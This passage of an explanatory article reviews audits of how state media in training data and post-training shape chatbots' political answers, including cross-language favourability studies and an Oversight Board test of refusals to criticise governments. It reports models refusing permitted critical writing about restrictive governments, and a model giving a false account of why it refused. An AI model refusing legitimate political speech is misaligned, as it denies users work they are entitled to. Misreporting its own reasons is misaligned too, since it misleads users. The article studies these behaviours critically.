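The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese before the experiment, so the official text was probably new to it, and a few thousand articles probably made up a large part of all its Chinese training data. That stage of training used only scripted articles, whereas matches make up less than a quarter of CulturaX documents even on the most heavily controlled subjects. The researchers also caution that documents seen late in training have more influence than early ones. They got similar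 results with Llama 3.1, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

### The same question in two languages

If text in a given language mostly affects answers in that language, commercial models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In their fourth study, whose design they registered in advance, Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. On 70 questions about Chinese politics, the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing.

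They repeated the test on more models, using a language model as the judge. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from the press of a government friendly to those countries.

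The fifth study used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of Chinese speakers' political requests to ChatGPT, half were for written text, such as school essays and work documents, and 30% were for information or opinions. Any slant could therefore also reach people who read these texts without using the chatbot.

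The sixth study covered 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, such as Hungary, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The local-language answers favoured the government more in countries with less press freedom. In countries with the freest press, the two languages gave similar results, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

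Countries with little press freedom differ from other countries in many ways. Some, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, probably also have little text online, so government sites could make up a large share of it even without censorship. Waight and colleagues expect influence to be strongest in languages that are scarce in the training data. They also ran a small study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, and interpret it as evidence that institutions other than state media can influence models in the same way. That supports the mechanism they propose, but it also suggests that a government doesn't need to control the press to have this influence.

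The researchers ran these audits between November 2023 and February 2025, so the models are old. Waight and colleagues publish replications of the second, fourth and sixth studies on their website, using models current in 2026.

### Ten models asked to criticise governments

The Oversight Board is a body of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten commercial models would criticise governments. The study covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). Each place had four targets of criticism, such as a named leader or the government as a whole.

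The study used seven prompts. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for an opinion, and two asked for text that justified or joked about violence. With five repetitions, this produced 13,524 usable answers. The researchers sent all the prompts in English from an Australian internet address in March 2026.

The models refused to write the flyer or limerick in 34% of cases for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. With only ten places, the true figure could plausibly be from 2.8 to 27. The models refused to give an opinion or write about violence about equally often for the two groups.

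The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Google's two Gemini models behaved quite differently from each other, so training on web text doesn't always produce the pattern. It may depend on what developers do to a model after pretraining, though the two may also have been pretrained on different data.

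Speech laws don't fully explain the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where speech is free, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Meanwhile, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Turkey's president, although Turkey enforces laws against such criticism. The models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems, and writing about Taiwan often mentions China. (The Oversight Board's table on Taiwan contradicts its text for five other models. The two agree if the figures are in alphabetical order by model and the labels are not, so the labels are probably wrong.)

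A refusal also doesn't mean that a model favours a government. When the models did give opinions, they were less likely to say that a user should support a restrictive government, but also less likely to say that there were good reasons to protest against one. In 133 of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, the model's reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places. Much of the reluctance to endorse protest looks like concern for the user's safety, which is different from the favourable attitude that Waight and colleagues measured.

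DeepSeek's models are an exception. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's opinions about China's authorities were favourable, and so were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's. Only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's opinions about Turkey's authorities were favourable, so its favourable opinions do not extend to every restrictive government.

The Oversight Board says it cannot determine what caused these refusals. Bias in the training data, side effects of post-training and deliberate company restrictions could produce them, alone or together. The Board suggests that weak associations from training data may explain some of the differences and that post-training more probably explains the consistent ones, but its test doesn't separate these two explanations.

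The Board warns that models' own explanations are unreliable accounts of why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it could not make flyers against any political leader, then made all five that the researchers requested about Donald Trump.

### Rival explanations for the audit results

Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China for reasons unrelated to state media, such as national pride, and a question in Chinese may lead a model to write for a Chinese reader. Waight and colleagues show that answers in Chinese aren't more positive about everything, since the difference disappears for most other countries. In the 37-country study, they asked about China and the United States in each local language, and the link with press freedom did not appear. Pride alone doesn't explain why languages from countries with a free press show no such effect.

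Only the experiment with Llama 2 separates scripted news from other Chinese text. In that experiment, training on even ordinary web text made the model somewhat more favourable, so Chinese writing in general may account for part of the difference in commercial models. But ordinary text from China is also censored, so we can't tell from it what people would write without state control.

Comparing languages gives only a relative result. A model that is neutral about China in Chinese and harsh in English would look the same in the audit as one that is favorable in Chinese and neutral in English. For the 37 countries, Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with Spanish, and again with Chinese, in place of English. The results held, except for Claude Sonnet when they used Chinese.

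To hide which answer came from which language, the researchers translated one of the two, which may have changed its tone and distorted the comparison. To correct for this, they showed judges pairs in both languages. Suppose the Chinese answer is more favourable by d, and translation makes any text seem more favourable by t. The difference looks like d + t when both answers appear in English, because the Chinese one is translated, and d − t when both appear in Chinese, because the English one is. The average is d, provided translation adds the same amount in each direction. Averaging also can't correct for the wording of the question, because a word such as "democracy" may have different associations in the two languages.

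Judges can be biased. In most of the audits, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's. The human comparison gave the same result as the automated one, and correcting the automated judgments with a sample of human labels changed little. The refusals that the Oversight Board measured were easier to judge, and its classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. But the reviewers counted a limerick with no criticism in it as a refusal, so a model with no negative information about Cambodia's king would appear to protect him. Bias matters more in Ceron and colleagues' study, because a language model judged the stance of every document. If that model tends to misread documents as agreeing with its own opinions, and the tested models share those opinions, the correlation will be too high.

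Post-training is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Developers may train their chatbots to give balanced political answers mostly with English examples, which would leave Chinese answers closer to the pretraining text. The slant would still come from the corpus, but the difference between languages would depend on uneven post-training. Waight and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by giving every version of Llama 2 the same fine-tuning, but they can't do that for commercial models. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. Such a large difference in both languages suggests that a developer's own choices, or the rules it must follow, can matter more than the language of the question, although the two companies' corpora presumably differ too.

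Companies may also limit criticism for fear of legal trouble. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise Thailand's king because it was "unable to generate content that... violates lèse-majesté laws", although no such law applied to a user in Australia. The Oversight Board notes that all six developers tell users not to break local laws. A model could have learned this caution from a company's rules or from the many web pages that describe arrests in Thailand. Meta and DeepSeek release the weights of the models the Board tested, so researchers could look for a base version and run the same prompts on it. If a base model wrote about Thailand's king as readily as about Britain's, the refusals would have to come from later training.

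Waight and colleagues found that the language of a question changes how favourable a chatbot's answer is. Their real-user study left out refusals, so it covers only what chatbots say when they answer. The Oversight Board found that the subject of a request changes whether a model will help. It tested only in English, where Chinese state media should have the least influence, so its result is weak support for the claim that state media shapes chatbots. These differences are reasons to keep the two audits apart, although the Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) presents them as signs of one problem.

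### Reactions and possible remedies

Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the study of state media. Some commentators have gone further than the evidence. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to "expect your chatbot to parrot propaganda". But the audits show which of two answers is more favourable, and even the more favourable answer is often mild. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in Chinese whether China is a democracy, it said that this depends on how one defines the word. The Oversight Board found refusals that Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, describes as censorship. The Board says only that they could amount to censorship by proxy, intended or not.

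Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expect some to try. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School who worked on neither study, told the Associated Press that developers should not treat thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of independent sources. Removing duplicates in the usual way would only partly achieve this, because newspapers often reword the official story.

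Companies could also remove the difference between languages without changing the corpus, for example by having a model answer every question in English and then translating the answer. Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the influence without removing it. It would also make their audit useless, because the audit can detect a slant only when it is stronger in one language than in another.
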